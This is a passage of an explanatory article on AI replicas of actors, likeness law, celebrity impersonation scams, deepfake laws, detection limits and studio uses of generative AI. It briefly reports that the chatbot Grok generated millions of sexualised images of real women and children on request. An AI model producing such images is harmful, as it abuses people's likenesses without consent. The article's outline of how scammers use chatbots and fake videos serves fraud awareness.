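The senators' concern is serious because a right to forbid every copy of one's face would also let people forbid mockery, so lawmakers and negotiators have written exceptions. California's section 3344 requires no consent for news, public affairs, sports broadcasts or political campaigns. The 2023 union contract exempts independently created replicas where the First Amendment protects the use, such as for comment, criticism, satire, parody or biographical work. A comedy show that used an AI replica of Bullock to make fun of her would have a strong defence.

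Works that are creative but not critical are harder to judge. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), which concerned drawings of the Three Stooges, California's Supreme Court asked whether the artist had transformed the likeness or merely reproduced it and sold the celebrity's fame. An appeal court applied that test in *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), about a video game with realistic copies of a rock band. It let the band's claim go ahead, partly because the copies did exactly what the band was famous for. However, another appeal court threw out Olivia de Havilland's suit over a television drama that portrayed her without permission. An actress played de Havilland in that series, though, and courts have had little chance to decide how far the same freedom extends to a replica.

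Screen Culture and KH Studio called their trailers "parody" for a while, but a court would look at whether a video made fun of anything, regardless of its label.

### Finding the copies

YouTube introduced a likeness-detection tool in October 2025 to help people find videos that use their faces. It tested the tool with clients of a Hollywood talent agency, then released it, at first to members of its Partner Program. The user supplies an identity document and a short video of their face. The tool then searches uploads for matches, much as Content ID searches for copyrighted footage, and lists them for review. The user can ask YouTube to take a video down.

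The tool lets users request a video's removal, but YouTube decides whether to remove it, taking parody and satire into account. At launch, the tool detected faces but not voices, and it didn't let users claim a video's advertising income, unlike Content ID, which lets studios do so. There is no public sign that Bullock uses the tool.

Another approach is to record permission in advance. RSL Media, a non-profit that Cate Blanchett co-founded, planned to open a public registry in June 2026 where creative workers could grant or refuse AI uses of their work and likeness. The registry's value depends on whether AI companies consult it.

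### The rules in five cases

Suppose Warner Bros. wanted a younger Bullock for a flashback in a third *Practical Magic*. If it had hired her for the film, it would have to describe the use and get her consent. She would very likely be on a Schedule F deal, so the contract would guarantee her no extra pay, and her lawyers would have to negotiate for it. If it had not hired her, it would need her written consent and would have to pay at least a day performer's rate. That minimum protects a little-known actor but would matter little to Bullock. California's rule about vague contract terms would hardly help her either, since she has lawyers and a union. A star's protection is that she can refuse and the studio can't easily replace her.

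Val Kilmer had signed on to play a Catholic priest in the independent film *As Deep as the Grave* but became too ill to shoot his scenes, and he died in April 2025. The film-makers, the brothers Coerte and John Voorhees, then recreated him with generative AI. The AI Kilmer is on screen for about an hour and 17 minutes of a film that runs over three hours, and John Voorhees put the cost in "the thousands" of dollars (Lang, 2026, *Val Kilmer resurrected by AI in new film*). Kilmer could no longer refuse, but his estate approved the project, supplied material and received payment. ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) reported on 3 December that the production company expected to release the film in 2027.

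If a dead performer gave no consent, the union requires the producer to get it from the performer's authorised representative, or from the union if no representative can be found. The brothers say they followed the union's guidelines. They may have done more than the contract required, because its 2023 rules for independently created replicas apply to films that started shooting after the rules took effect, and AP (2026) reported that this one was shot several years ago.

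John Voorhees has gone further and described the film as having an A-list celebrity "who's given his consent to be an AI character", but the known permission for the replica came from Kilmer's estate. It is plausible that Kilmer would have agreed, since he had agreed to act in the film, had used AI to recreate his voice after throat cancer damaged it and, according to his daughter Mercedes, was optimistic about new technology. The replica also does things he never did, such as speak Navajo. Coerte Voorhees told Vanity Fair that it was best to let the AI do as much as possible on its own, which is hard to reconcile with his brother's claim that the performance is "as true as possible to what Val wanted". The procedure was about as careful as any has been for a posthumous replica, but it doesn't show what Kilmer would have thought of the scenes.

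The company Xicoia launched the "AI actor" Tilly Norwood in 2025 and released a music video with it in March 2026. SAG-AFTRA has condemned it. A synthetic performer has no right of publicity, and a real actor would have a claim only if Norwood were recognisably a copy of them. Under the union's 2023 contract, a producer who types an actor's name and a facial feature, such as the eyes, into an AI system needs the actor's consent if the result recognisably has that feature. Otherwise, the main obstacle to using Norwood is the contract's "significant additional value" condition. That condition applies only if a producer bound by the contract casts Norwood in a human role, so Xicoia can put Norwood in its own music videos without asking the union.

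If the maker of the AI pictures of Bullock with her children invented the children's faces, as her story suggests, the pictures copy only Bullock's likeness. Viewers may still take the children for hers because they are standing next to her, but likeness law offers little protection when a picture does not show her children's real faces. A joke picture that sells nothing probably falls outside California's statute anyway. If somebody used the children's real faces in an advertisement, the law would require a parent's consent, and Bullock's position would be strong. The union's new protection for minors covers children whom producers employ, so it would not apply.

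The union contract doesn't cover the fan trailers Boorstin asked about. It binds only producers who have signed it, so its consent rules and arbitration process don't apply to someone who makes a trailer with a Midjourney subscription. Warner Bros. could act if a trailer used its footage or characters, or claim the advertising money instead, but the studio would make that choice.

Bullock's claim would rest on the right of publicity, and its strength would depend on the video. A trailer that earns advertising money from a realistic Bullock, acting in the sort of film she is famous for, looks much like the video game's use of the rock band. The uploader would answer that the trailer is a creative work and doesn't sell anything, and would have the stronger case if the trailer had no advertising and an honest title. Bullock would also have to find the uploader, and a lawsuit over one video would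 leave the others up. For now she can ask YouTube to remove a video, and NO FAKES would let her demand it unless the video fell under an exception.

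## Fraud and abuse with copied faces

Criminals were using Bullock's name to take money from her fans more than a year before she warned about evil uses of AI. On 3 February 2025 she told People magazine in a statement that she did not use social media, so any account claiming to belong to her or to people close to her was a fake, set up "for financial gain or to exploit people around me". *Sandra Bullock shares 'deep concern' for family's safety after social media fraud* (Najib, 2025) quotes her as saying that she was helping law enforcement. The Mercury's *Scam alert! Sandra Bullock's warning about fake accounts on social media* adds that she had asked the police to investigate.

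Her sister, the baking teacher Gesine Bullock-Prado, had complained on Instagram the day before that strangers were running Facebook accounts in her name. Men were writing to Bullock-Prado's home and business because they thought one of these accounts had led them into a relationship with Bullock. Some had sent thousands of dollars. Bullock-Prado blamed "crime rings". Posing as the sister helps a criminal because few fans know how she writes or speaks, and an introduction through a relative makes it more believable that a star would be in touch with an ordinary person.

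Neither sister mentioned AI, and these reports do not establish that the criminals used it. They could have succeeded with just a stolen photograph and patience. Bullock and the talk-show host Ellen DeGeneres had also sued over an older kind of misuse, fake online endorsements, and SAG-AFTRA publicly supported their lawsuit.

### The AI videos of Bullock

There is much better evidence of AI in a set of TikTok videos from the summer of 2026. *Prebunk*, Tereszcuk's article that July for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes them. ("Prebunking" means warning people about a falsehood before they meet it.) An imitation Bullock talks to the camera, insists she is real and invites viewers to text her or tell her their personal problems. In one version she has a British accent. In some clips she offers a new truck or a visit to her mansion to people who send their address.

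Tereszcuk ran the video with the truck through a detection program, which scored it 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. The article gives no scores for the other videos, but a detector is hardly needed to tell they are fake, since several accounts claimed to be the real Bullock and at least two of them carried the same video.

Tereszcuk names no victim or sum of money. The videos ask for viewers' home addresses, and it is reasonable to infer that they are the start of a fraud, because a film star has no use for strangers' addresses. Answering also shows the scammer that a viewer believes the video. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, lists Bullock in *Think Blake Shelton or Kevin Costner Is Really Messaging You?* among the stars whose impostors have recently prompted many calls to its fraud helpline, but it does not say how many of those callers had seen a video.

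### How an impersonation scam works

The scammer first needs to make contact with a fan. A fan comments on a star's page, and an account posing as the star or the star's manager replies with thanks. This was easy long before AI, but a convincing video can now draw in fans who would have ignored a written message.

Then the scammer builds trust, often over months of compliments and confidences. This used to be the most laborious part because somebody had to write to each victim every day in the victim's language. A chatbot can now do most of that writing. Image generators and voice-cloning programs can supply a selfie or a spoken greeting on request, and KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) also mentions AI-made identity documents.

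Early on, the scammer also moves the conversation to a private service such as WhatsApp, away from moderators and other fans who might recognise the trick. AI makes little difference to this step because the scammer needs only one plausible sentence to suggest the move.

Finally the scammer asks for money, perhaps for a charity, an investment, a fee to meet the star or a sudden emergency. AARP's *Celebrity Impostor Scams Are Rising* describes a 66-year-old woman in Massachusetts who lost nearly $100,000 to someone posing as James Spader. The impostor asked her for a $10,000 "loan" for their holiday together, claiming that his management team controlled his money. She had packed and was waiting for him to collect her. AI can help invent such a story, but the victim still has to send the money by bank transfer, gift card or cryptocurrency, so a bank has a chance to stop it.

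The best-known case involving AI pictures is that of Anne, a 53-year-old Frenchwoman who believed for more than a year that she was in a relationship with Brad Pitt. She lost her life savings, about $850,000. *Brad Pitt slams 'awful' AI scammers who faked relationship* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the scammers used fake social media accounts, WhatsApp messages and image-generating software. They told her that Pitt needed kidney treatment and that his divorce from Angelina Jolie had frozen his bank accounts. Anne, who was going through a divorce herself, was suspicious at first, but she said she was not used to social media and did not really understand what was happening.

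It is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. When French television showed the pictures in January 2025, including selfies of "Pitt" in a hospital bed, many people online found them laughably bad. They may still have helped to overcome Anne's doubts, since she saw them one at a time from someone she trusted. But two women in Spain had lost €352,000 to another Pitt impersonator, and the police account of that case, as Nolan relays it, mentions a fan page and an imagined romance but no AI. AI may matter more by letting a gang handle more victims at once, though nobody appears to have measured this.

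Anne became severely depressed and needed hospital treatment. She was mocked so heavily that the broadcaster, TF1, withdrew the programme. Netflix France and Toulouse's football club both posted jokes about the case and later deleted them. Such public ridicule gives future victims good reason to tell no one what happened to them.

### What the loss figures count

Two US agencies publish the main figures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, collects reports of all kinds of fraud, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints about online crime. Their data overlap, so their totals cannot be added together.

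| Reported US losses in 2025 | Total | Part linked to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Imposter scams (FTC) | $3.5 billion | Not given |
| Romance scams (FTC) | About $1.48 billion | Not given |
| Confidence and romance fraud (FBI) | $929 million | $19.0 million |
| Investment fraud (FBI) | $8.6 billion | $632 million |
| All internet crime (FBI) | $20.9 billion | $893 million |

Most of the $3.5 billion is unrelated to film stars. The FTC (2026) attributes nearly $1 billion to people posing as businesses, chiefly banks, and about $920 million to people posing as government agencies. Neither agency gives a separate figure for false celebrities. According to Quartz (2026), roughly four in five people who report an impostor have lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest is $700.

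An FTC (2026) consumer alert gives romance scam losses as "$1.48 million", evidently a slip for billion, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* had already reported more than $1.16 billion for the first nine months of the year. The alert also puts the loss at $2,020 "per person", which must be a median, not an average. In the third quarter, about 11,200 people lost $398 million, an average of some $35,000 each, while the median was $2,218. The average is so much higher because a small number of victims lose sums more like Anne's.

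The FBI first tracked AI separately in its 2025 figures. It counted a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentioned AI, according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising. On that basis, AI accounts for about 2% of losses to romance scams and 7% of losses to investment scams. The true shares are probably much higher, because victims who recognised the pictures as AI-made would probably not have paid. A few complainants may also have blamed AI wrongly. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026), although they may have had more money to lose.

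### False endorsements

A false endorsement uses a star's face to sell something to many people at once, without having to befriend any of them. AARP's examples include fake versions of Elon Musk promoting cryptocurrency, Bill Gates describing bogus cures for Alzheimer's disease, and the judges of the television programme *Shark Tank* recommending diet gummies. The FBI also describes investment clubs that recruit with AI-made videos of celebrities and executives. These frauds account for part of the $632 million in AI-linked investment losses, but no one has published how much.

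Many such videos run as paid advertisements, so a platform may earn money from them. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes a September 2026 notice in which the FTC complained that platforms "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", legitimate or not. Platforms can reduce the problem. According to Google's own safety report, relayed by PPC Land, reports of deepfake scam advertisements fell 90% after the company tightened its policy on celebrity impersonation, though the number of scams may not have fallen as much.

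The FTC (2026) is asking the public whether to update its impersonation rule to address the role of platforms. The current rule, from 2024, covers people who pose as government agencies or businesses. It does not cover romance scammers who pose as Bullock, so a stronger version might do little for her fans unless the FTC also extended it to cover impersonation of individuals.

### Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

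A sexual deepfake harms the person it shows even if no viewer believes it. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had it alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis and sexual poses. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images of men, women and children over 11 days.

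Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the group's estimate does not separate altered photographs of real people from figures Grok invented. The estimate therefore cannot show how many people had their likeness abused. X first responded by limiting image editing to paying users. Five days later, it restricted Grok's ability to undress real people.

The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces this requirement and sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). The requirement applies broadly to websites and apps that host user content, and platforms that fail to comply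 face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). If a platform doesn't respond within 48 hours, the victim can report it to the FTC through a special website (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

This is a much stronger remedy than the ones Bullock has against a fan trailer, because the platform must remove the image by a deadline if the request is valid. The victim still has to find the image first, and may have to file again if someone generates a slightly different picture, since it is not an identical copy. The Act does not cover the videos that Lead Stories found, in which a fully dressed Bullock asks for a phone number. The NO FAKES bill would, and the senators who raised free-speech objections to it thought they could settle them before a full vote, according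 to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

### Why detection helps only partly

Platforms and fact-checkers use detectors, which are typically programs trained on large numbers of real and AI-made videos to recognise the statistical traces that generators leave. Suppose that 1% of the videos on a platform are fake, and that a detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 2% of the real videos. These figures are assumptions, and fairly generous ones. Among 10,000 videos there are then 100 fakes and 9,900 real ones. The detector flags 95 of the fakes and 198 of the real videos, 293 in all. The chance that a flagged video is fake is therefore

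95 ÷ (95 + 198) ≈ 0.32

or about a third. A platform that deleted everything the detector flagged would remove two real videos for every fake, and would still miss five fakes. The detector performs so badly because real videos are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the fakes do.

The same detector's flags are far more reliable for videos that are already suspect. If half the videos from accounts claiming to be "the real Sandra Bullock" are fake, about 98% of the ones it flags will be fake. Tereszcuk tested a video of this kind, so its high score deserves more confidence than the same score for a random clip. The 99.9% is the program's own estimate for that one video, not a measure of how often the program is right.

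Detectors have other weaknesses. A scammer can run a video through the same public tools and keep altering it until it passes. Detectors also don't measure harm. They would correctly flag an honestly labelled fan trailer but miss a stolen photograph or a fake account that only sends text, so they might not have caught the Facebook accounts in Bullock-Prado's name.

Human viewers are no more reliable. Lead Stories tells them to look for garbled writing, objects that pass through each other, clothes that change between shots and flat, unnatural speech. A few seconds of one person talking to the camera leaves little room for such mistakes, and newer generators make fewer of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* quotes the FBI as saying that synthetic material is becoming "increasingly difficult to detect and easier to make". A visible glitch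 or an AI label is good evidence that a video is AI-made, but a video without either may be AI-made too.

### What being "cautious and aware" can achieve

The best advice for viewers works just as well against a flawless fake as a poor one, because it doesn't depend on spotting the fake. The FBI told AARP that people should never send money to someone they have met only online or by phone. Pitt's publicist, Matthew Hiltzik, says fans should assume that any message from a celebrity is false. Fans lose almost nothing by following these rules, because stars very rarely write to strangers.

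Following the rules is harder once the relationship has begun. Both Anne and the woman in Massachusetts had early doubts but carried on. AARP also describes a 71-year-old in Tennessee who believes she is in touch with the actor Sam Heughan, although her family has told her from the start that it is a scam. Advice to "be aware" is useful before somebody meets the false star, but may come too late afterwards.

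A warning from an outsider can still help. In 2025 an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom had not known they were being cheated. The bureau estimates the warnings saved about $226 million. Another FBI team works with banks to freeze suspicious transfers. In 2025 it stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals tried to take in the cases it handled. Most of that team's work has historically involved business email fraud, so its success rate for romance scams may well be lower, especially when the victim insists the payment is genuine.

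Platforms can act earlier than banks, before the conversation becomes private. Nearly 60% of people who lost money to a romance scam in 2025 said it began on social media, according to FTC (2026) data, and scams that began on Facebook cost people more than those from any other social platform. Facebook's size probably explains some of this, but Bullock-Prado's complaint suggests that it doesn't explain everything. Meta owns both Facebook and Instagram, yet she said that Instagram warned her about possible impostors while Facebook left up accounts she had reported. Checking new uploads against known scam videos is also easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar video is fake, and it would catch the clips that accounts impersonating Bullock copy from one another.

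A star can warn fans and pay people to hunt for impostors. Reese Witherspoon told her followers in a video that she would never contact them to get anything from them. The detection company Loti AI says it has removed nearly 8,000 accounts impersonating one client, the country singer Lainey Wilson, which shows that fake accounts can be removed but also that new ones are easy to open. LaQuishe Wright, who manages social media for actors including Channing Tatum, says that new fakes always appear.

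Bullock's 2025 warning was simple because she had no social media accounts, so any account in her name was fake. That changed when she joined Instagram in February 2026. Fans can now check her genuine account, but they have to know which one it is.

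## What studios use AI for

Bullock called for "constructive" and "creative" uses of AI without naming one, and Abdy said only that AI had to be a tool for storytellers. Their remarks could cover anything from removing hiss from a recording to generating a whole film. In August 2026 a group of film-makers and technologists published a scheme for telling such uses apart.

The producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, had been convening the group privately since November 2023. Kennedy's films include *E.T.* and *Jurassic Park*, and she ran Lucasfilm until January 2026, according to Magpie. Most of the other participants remain anonymous. The group's paper, *Human Generative Workflows*, appeared in *First Look*, from the Hollywood trade publication The Ankler. Two of The Ankler's journalists had attended the meetings, so it is not a neutral source, but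 its article describes the proposal as "an argument, not yet an industry standard".

### Sorting by control

The group complains that people use the word AI for both software that removes noise from a picture and a prompted performance that replaces an actor. It proposes sorting uses by how much a person controls the result. The scheme covers only what ends up on screen, so it excludes the few pictures a designer might generate while thinking about a set.

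Utility techniques do jobs that have a correct answer, and many are already built into ordinary editing software. One is rotoscoping, which means tracing an actor's outline in every frame so that an effects artist can put something behind them. The tracing is correct if it follows the edges of the actor's body and clothes. Other examples are sharpening, separating voices from background sound, and erasing the wires that hold up a stunt performer. Filmmakers on most productions use these tools without thinking of them as AI.

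In a human generative workflow, a model generates part of the picture, but artists supply its source material, set its limits and correct its output at every step. They usually work in professional effects programs, often with small models trained on their own artwork.

Material is machine-generated when it comes from a prompt and the model determines the details, even if the prompt is long or clever. The classification depends on whether the user controls the specific expressive elements of the output, such as a particular face, a fold in a curtain, or the movement of a hand.

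The group left out training data, licensing, consent and the effects on workers, saying that those questions need their own discussions. Limiting the paper's scope was reasonable, but it means that a "human generative workflow" isn't necessarily an ethical one. A film could meet the definition in every shot and still depend on a model trained on artists' work without their consent.

Some film-makers have said outright that they did not use AI. The horror film *Heretic* (2024) ended with a credit saying that nobody had used generative AI to make it, and the series *Pluribus* closed with "This show was made by humans". The group points out that subcontractors on such projects must now work out, for each job, whether using a new feature in their usual software would break that promise.

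### What the Copyright Office protects

A studio can't stop others from using a shot it doesn't own, so the group gave each class a copyright label. These labels are much more definite than the law is.

The US Copyright Office restated in January 2025 that copyright requires a human author, as Khattak, Cohen and Taylor note in a paper on AI and film-making. The Office says that purely AI-generated material gets no protection and that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give the user enough control to count as the author. Copyright can protect human work that remains perceptible in the output, and a person's changes to the output or selection and arrangement of it. The Office decides case by case, and protection covers only the human contributions.

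| Class | Test of human control | The group's label | The Office's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility tools | The job has a correct answer | Copyrightable | AI elements don't cost the larger human work its protection |
| Human generative workflow | Artists supply inputs and correct outputs throughout | Copyrightable | Case by case, human contributions only |
| Machine-generated | The model determines the details | Not copyrightable, or "likely" not | No protection for the output, possibly some for its arrangement |

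The two agree well enough about utility tools. For human generative workflows, the group has simplified "it depends" to "yes". A film made this way would very probably have copyright as a whole, but a rival might still be free to copy a particular texture or cloud that the model supplied. The label for machine-generated material slightly understates the protection available. If someone writes a script, generates 900 clips and edits them into a story, the script and the edit are human work that can be protected, even if anyone is free to take the individual clips.

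In one example from the Copyright Office's January 2025 report, an artist gave a hand drawing to an image generator, which produced a realistic picture based on it. The Office registered the parts of the drawing still visible in the picture and excluded what the software had added.

### InterPositive and the missing shot

On 5 March 2026 Netflix announced that it had bought InterPositive, a 16-person company that the actor and director Ben Affleck founded in 2022. Netflix didn't disclose the price at the time, but *How Netflix is using AI to personalize streaming* (Lazzaro, 2026) gives it as $587 million.

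InterPositive's tools start from a production's dailies, the raw footage from each day of shooting. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck describes filming private footage on a soundstage to train a first model in "visual logic and editorial consistency". A production then adapts the model to its own scenes. TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck's AI Production Startup* reports that the model learns "solely" from one production's dailies, which conflicts with Affleck's account of the earlier soundstage training. Each film probably adjusts a general model with its own footage.

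A patent that InterPositive received in December 2025 describes one part of the system. Follows (2026) read all 68 pages for *What does the patent behind Netflix's acquisition of Ben Affleck's AI company actually do?* Engineers collect video clips with descriptions, extract single frames and label each one with details of how it was shot, such as the focal length of the lens, the camera's angle and movement, and how much of the picture is in focus. A model trained on these examples can label new footage in the same terms. This should let a director request changes in the language used on set ("the same shot on a longer lens") instead of describing a picture to a chatbot.

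Follows doubts that many film-makers would object to a model that extracts useful information from footage. He is probably right, but the patent he describes is for labelling pictures, while the arguments are about using AI to make them. Michigan Public (2026) quotes Affleck's list of uses, which ranges from the dull to the contentious: "remove the wires on stunts, reframe a shot, get a shot you missed".

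Wire removal is on the group's list of utility techniques. The model takes a finished shot and fills in the strip of sky behind the wire, and an artist checks for smears. This task has nearly one right answer, because a real sky was behind the wire. Lighting is less clear. An editor might correct a mistake by making a cloudy afternoon match the sunny morning before it, but a director could use the same tool to turn that afternoon into dusk, which is a new creative choice.

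A missed shot has no single correct version. If a director forgot to film a close-up of a letter on a table, the model can generate one from the wide shot, the lens information and other footage of the room. If the director then rejects it, asks for a lower angle and has an effects artist repaint the handwriting, the process fits the definition of a human generative workflow quite well. The case is much weaker if the director accepts the first attempt because it is late and the letter is on screen for only a second. If the missed shot is of an actor's face, the consent rules for replicas may apply. Affleck says that the models deal with film-making techniques "rather than performances", but TheWrap also quotes him as saying that the tool is "trained on the character that the actor has already built".

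InterPositive's software therefore falls into two of the group's classes, and possibly three. It is hard to find out how film-makers use it in practice. Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, said in March that it was not ready for every production and that Netflix would not require anyone to use it. In July the company still described it as "early days".

Affleck's own thriller *Animals* reached Netflix on 9 October 2026. Affleck said that he had used AI for "lots of things" in it but was "hesitant" to say which, according to GamesRadar+'s *Ben Affleck used AI for "lots of things"*. The Russian site Film Pro's *Бен Аффлек использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме* ("Ben Affleck used AI in his new film") adds that he used it mostly in post-production, and that he compared explaining it to a magician telling the audience about the second rabbit under the table. He also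 called his use of AI "ethical", as The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026) reports, but nobody can check that claim without knowing how he used it.

### *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*

The makers of the animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* have been far more open. Connie He, who had worked at Pixar on *Inside Out 2*, directed it with support from the AI company Google DeepMind, according to No Film School's *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short*. The six-minute film took a team of about 45 people and showed at the Tribeca Festival in June 2026. It is the group's main example of a human generative workflow.

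The artists first painted the look of the film by hand. Engineers then fine-tuned image and video models, meaning they trained them further on this small, specific set of paintings. Animators made rough versions of each scene with their usual programs. For one scene, the animator Ben Knight built rough 3D movement, and the researcher Andy Coenen used a fine-tuned version of Veo, Google's video model, to turn it into the painted style. Mattias Breitholtz drew another scene in rough 2D, and a fine-tuned image model converted it frame by frame. Google's *How animators and AI researchers made 'Dear Upstairs Neighbors'* explains that text alone couldn't convey the nuance the story needed.

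The animators decided how the characters move, when they pause and where they stand, and the model generated most of the visible surface. When the surface was wrong, the artists either painted over it and added the corrected pictures to the training set, or changed the input. Then they ran the model again.

Fine-tuning is practical for a small team because it need not alter the whole model. The group mentions a common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Part of a model might be a grid *W* of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, 16 million in all. LoRA leaves that grid alone and adds the product of two thin grids to it:

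*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *B* is 4,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,000, training has to set only 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the original count. A small collection of paintings can be enough to set those numbers.

The group describes the custom models in such workflows as trained on the team's own art "rather than the open internet". That is true of the fine-tuning, but Veo and Google's image model, Imagen, could already draw people, stairs and shadows because Google had trained them on a vastly larger stock of pictures and video made by other people. The short is strong evidence that artists can control generative software closely, but it has no bearing on the complaint about where the software got its abilities.

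The group also wants to say that every frame is "entirely human-authored". The Copyright Office probably wouldn't fully agree. By the reasoning it applied to the hand drawing, it would credit the team with the movement, staging and overpainting, but might not credit them with brushwork that the model added. This may matter little in practice, since anyone who copied the film would also copy the protected parts.

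Google had an interest in the example, since it supported the short and its vice-president for technology and society, Mira Lane, took part in the group's meetings. The method still looks genuine, and a company that wanted to show that artists are unnecessary would not choose to use 45 people for six minutes of film.

### Films made from prompts

The clearest examples of machine-generated footage are fan trailers made outside the studios, like those for *Practical Magic 2*. Fans edit the trailers, but a model determines almost everything about the picture, including the performance. Viewers who distrust "AI in film" because of these trailers are thinking of something quite unlike Connie He's short, and the group wants to end that confusion.

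A full-length studio film made this way is harder to find. The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* (2026) mentions *Run to the West*, a 2025 South Korean film promoted as the country's "first fully AI-assisted feature". Critics disliked its visuals and few people bought tickets. However, it had human actors, so it is a poor test of what prompts can do alone, and video models have improved since then.

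### Netflix's 300 titles

Netflix has published the largest figure for AI use by any studio. Its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (16 July 2026) reports that productions had used "GenAI workflows" in roughly 300 of its titles in 2026, mostly in post-production. The letter names *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and *The American Experiment* from the United States. It describes using AI to create larger crowds, historical battles and the wide opening shots that show where a story takes place.

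Netflix counted the titles itself and didn't define what qualified as a use of AI. The count covered every stage from first concept to delivery, so a series in which a designer generated one reference picture could count the same as one with a generated battle. The group's scheme covers only finished footage, so it would exclude the picture. Netflix also didn't give its total number of titles, so the share that used AI can't be calculated.

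In October, Netflix production executive Sung Q Lee told a panel at the Busan film festival that the company had used AI in "about 300" titles. The A.V. Club took this to cover the past few years, though the July letter had given about the same number for part of 2026 alone and described use as growing quickly. Lee may have been repeating the July figure, and he didn't list the titles. AI is probably now routine at Netflix in work that viewers don't notice, but the figure of 300 gives little indication of how much of any film was made with AI.

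Mohsen Mousavi, vice-president of Netflix's effects company Eyeline, told a conference in Turin that Eyeline films the actor first and then uses AI to change the location, crowd, lighting or even camera position, rather than generating shots from text. Film Pro's *«Не просто жмём кнопки»* ("We don't just press buttons") reports his estimate that generative models can do 60–70% of a job and that the last 30% is what matters in cinema. On that description, most of Eyeline's work is a human generative workflow, although Mousavi was speaking for a company that sells its artists' skill.

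### Half the cost of what?

On Netflix's July 2026 earnings call, co-CEO Ted Sarandos said that *The American Experiment*, a five-episode documentary with Martin Sheen as the voice of George Washington, contained 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage". He said the production had made this footage "twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options".

Sarandos was answering an analyst's question about savings from InterPositive, but he mentioned several other tools and didn't say that InterPositive had made this footage. He also gave no dollar figure and didn't say what the "previous options" were. They might have been conventional computer effects or costumed actors filmed on location, which have very different costs.

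He also said that AI had let the series expand in ways that "just wouldn't have been feasible before". If so, the production would never have paid for the more expensive version, and "half the cost" could be true even if AI increased its spending. Suppose the footage would once have cost $2 million and now costs $1 million. A producer who had planned to spend the $2 million saves $1 million, while one who had planned to do without the battles spends an extra $1 million and gets a better series.

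Even a real saving on effects shrinks when it is set against the whole film. The calculation is simple:

saving on the film = share of the budget affected × reduction in that share

A hypothetical film costs $100 million, including $30 million for effects and post-production. If AI halves the cost of a third of that work, that part falls from $10 million to $5 million. This saves 5% of the film's budget, because the cast, crew, sets, travel and catering cost the same as before.

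Newsshooter, a site for camera professionals, estimates that effects and post-production take up 15% to 50% of a budget. If AI halved that entire cost, it would save 7.5% to 25% of the budget. That is an upper limit for this kind of use, since post-production includes people watching, discussing and choosing, which a faster model doesn't do.

Time savings work similarly but are less predictable. Producing the battle scenes in half the time brings the release forward if the whole production is waiting for them, but not if the composer needs another two months anyway.

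The Korean director Kang Yun-sung claimed a much larger saving, telling the Busan panel that AI would cut the cost of his coming film *The Gulf of Aden* by around 40%. Even if AI halved the cost of the work it was used for, that work would have to make up 80% of the budget, so effects alone can't explain the figure. Kang said the shoot had also become simpler and somewhat shorter. This is plausible for a film set at sea, where boats, weather and distance make every day expensive. The figure is still Kang's own estimate, made for financing, of what an unreleased film would otherwise have cost.

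Even small percentage savings are worth having for Netflix, which may spend up to $20 billion on programmes in 2026, according to *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026). The price of InterPositive is about 3% of that, so a lasting saving of even 1% a year would repay it in about three years. Sarandos expects Netflix to spend the savings on more programmes, so its total budget would not fall. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Hollywood shouldn't fear AI* that cheaper effects will let more artists make more films. Netflix's plan is compatible with that, though more programmes would not necessarily mean more artists on each.

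### Warner Bros. and *The Wizard of Oz*

Abdy gave CNBC no examples from her own studio, but Warner Bros. had already let *The Wizard of Oz* (1939) be used in an AI project. A new version of the film opened in August 2025 at the Sphere, a Las Vegas venue whose screen curves over and around the audience. Sphere Entertainment, which runs the venue, made it with Google and effects artists, in partnership with Warner Bros. Discovery, the film's owner.

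The original picture is almost square and far too small for such a screen. The team used AI to add fine detail to the old frames and extend the scenery beyond their edges. It also generated legs for actors whom the 1939 camera had cut off at the waist, and added characters who had stood just outside the frame, giving them something to do. The team used the original film and production records as a guide for these additions.

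This one project includes work from most of the group's categories. Sharpening the old film is a utility technique. Extending a cornfield is a human generative workflow if artists direct and correct it. The added performances are harder to classify, because the group counts generated performances that replace human work as machine-generated, yet artists chose and adjusted these. The actors had died long before and had no say, and there is no correct answer to what a farmhand was doing off screen.

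Warner Bros. has also used Google's AI to write captions for unscripted programmes. Neither project involves the kind of AI imitation Boorstin raised with Bullock.

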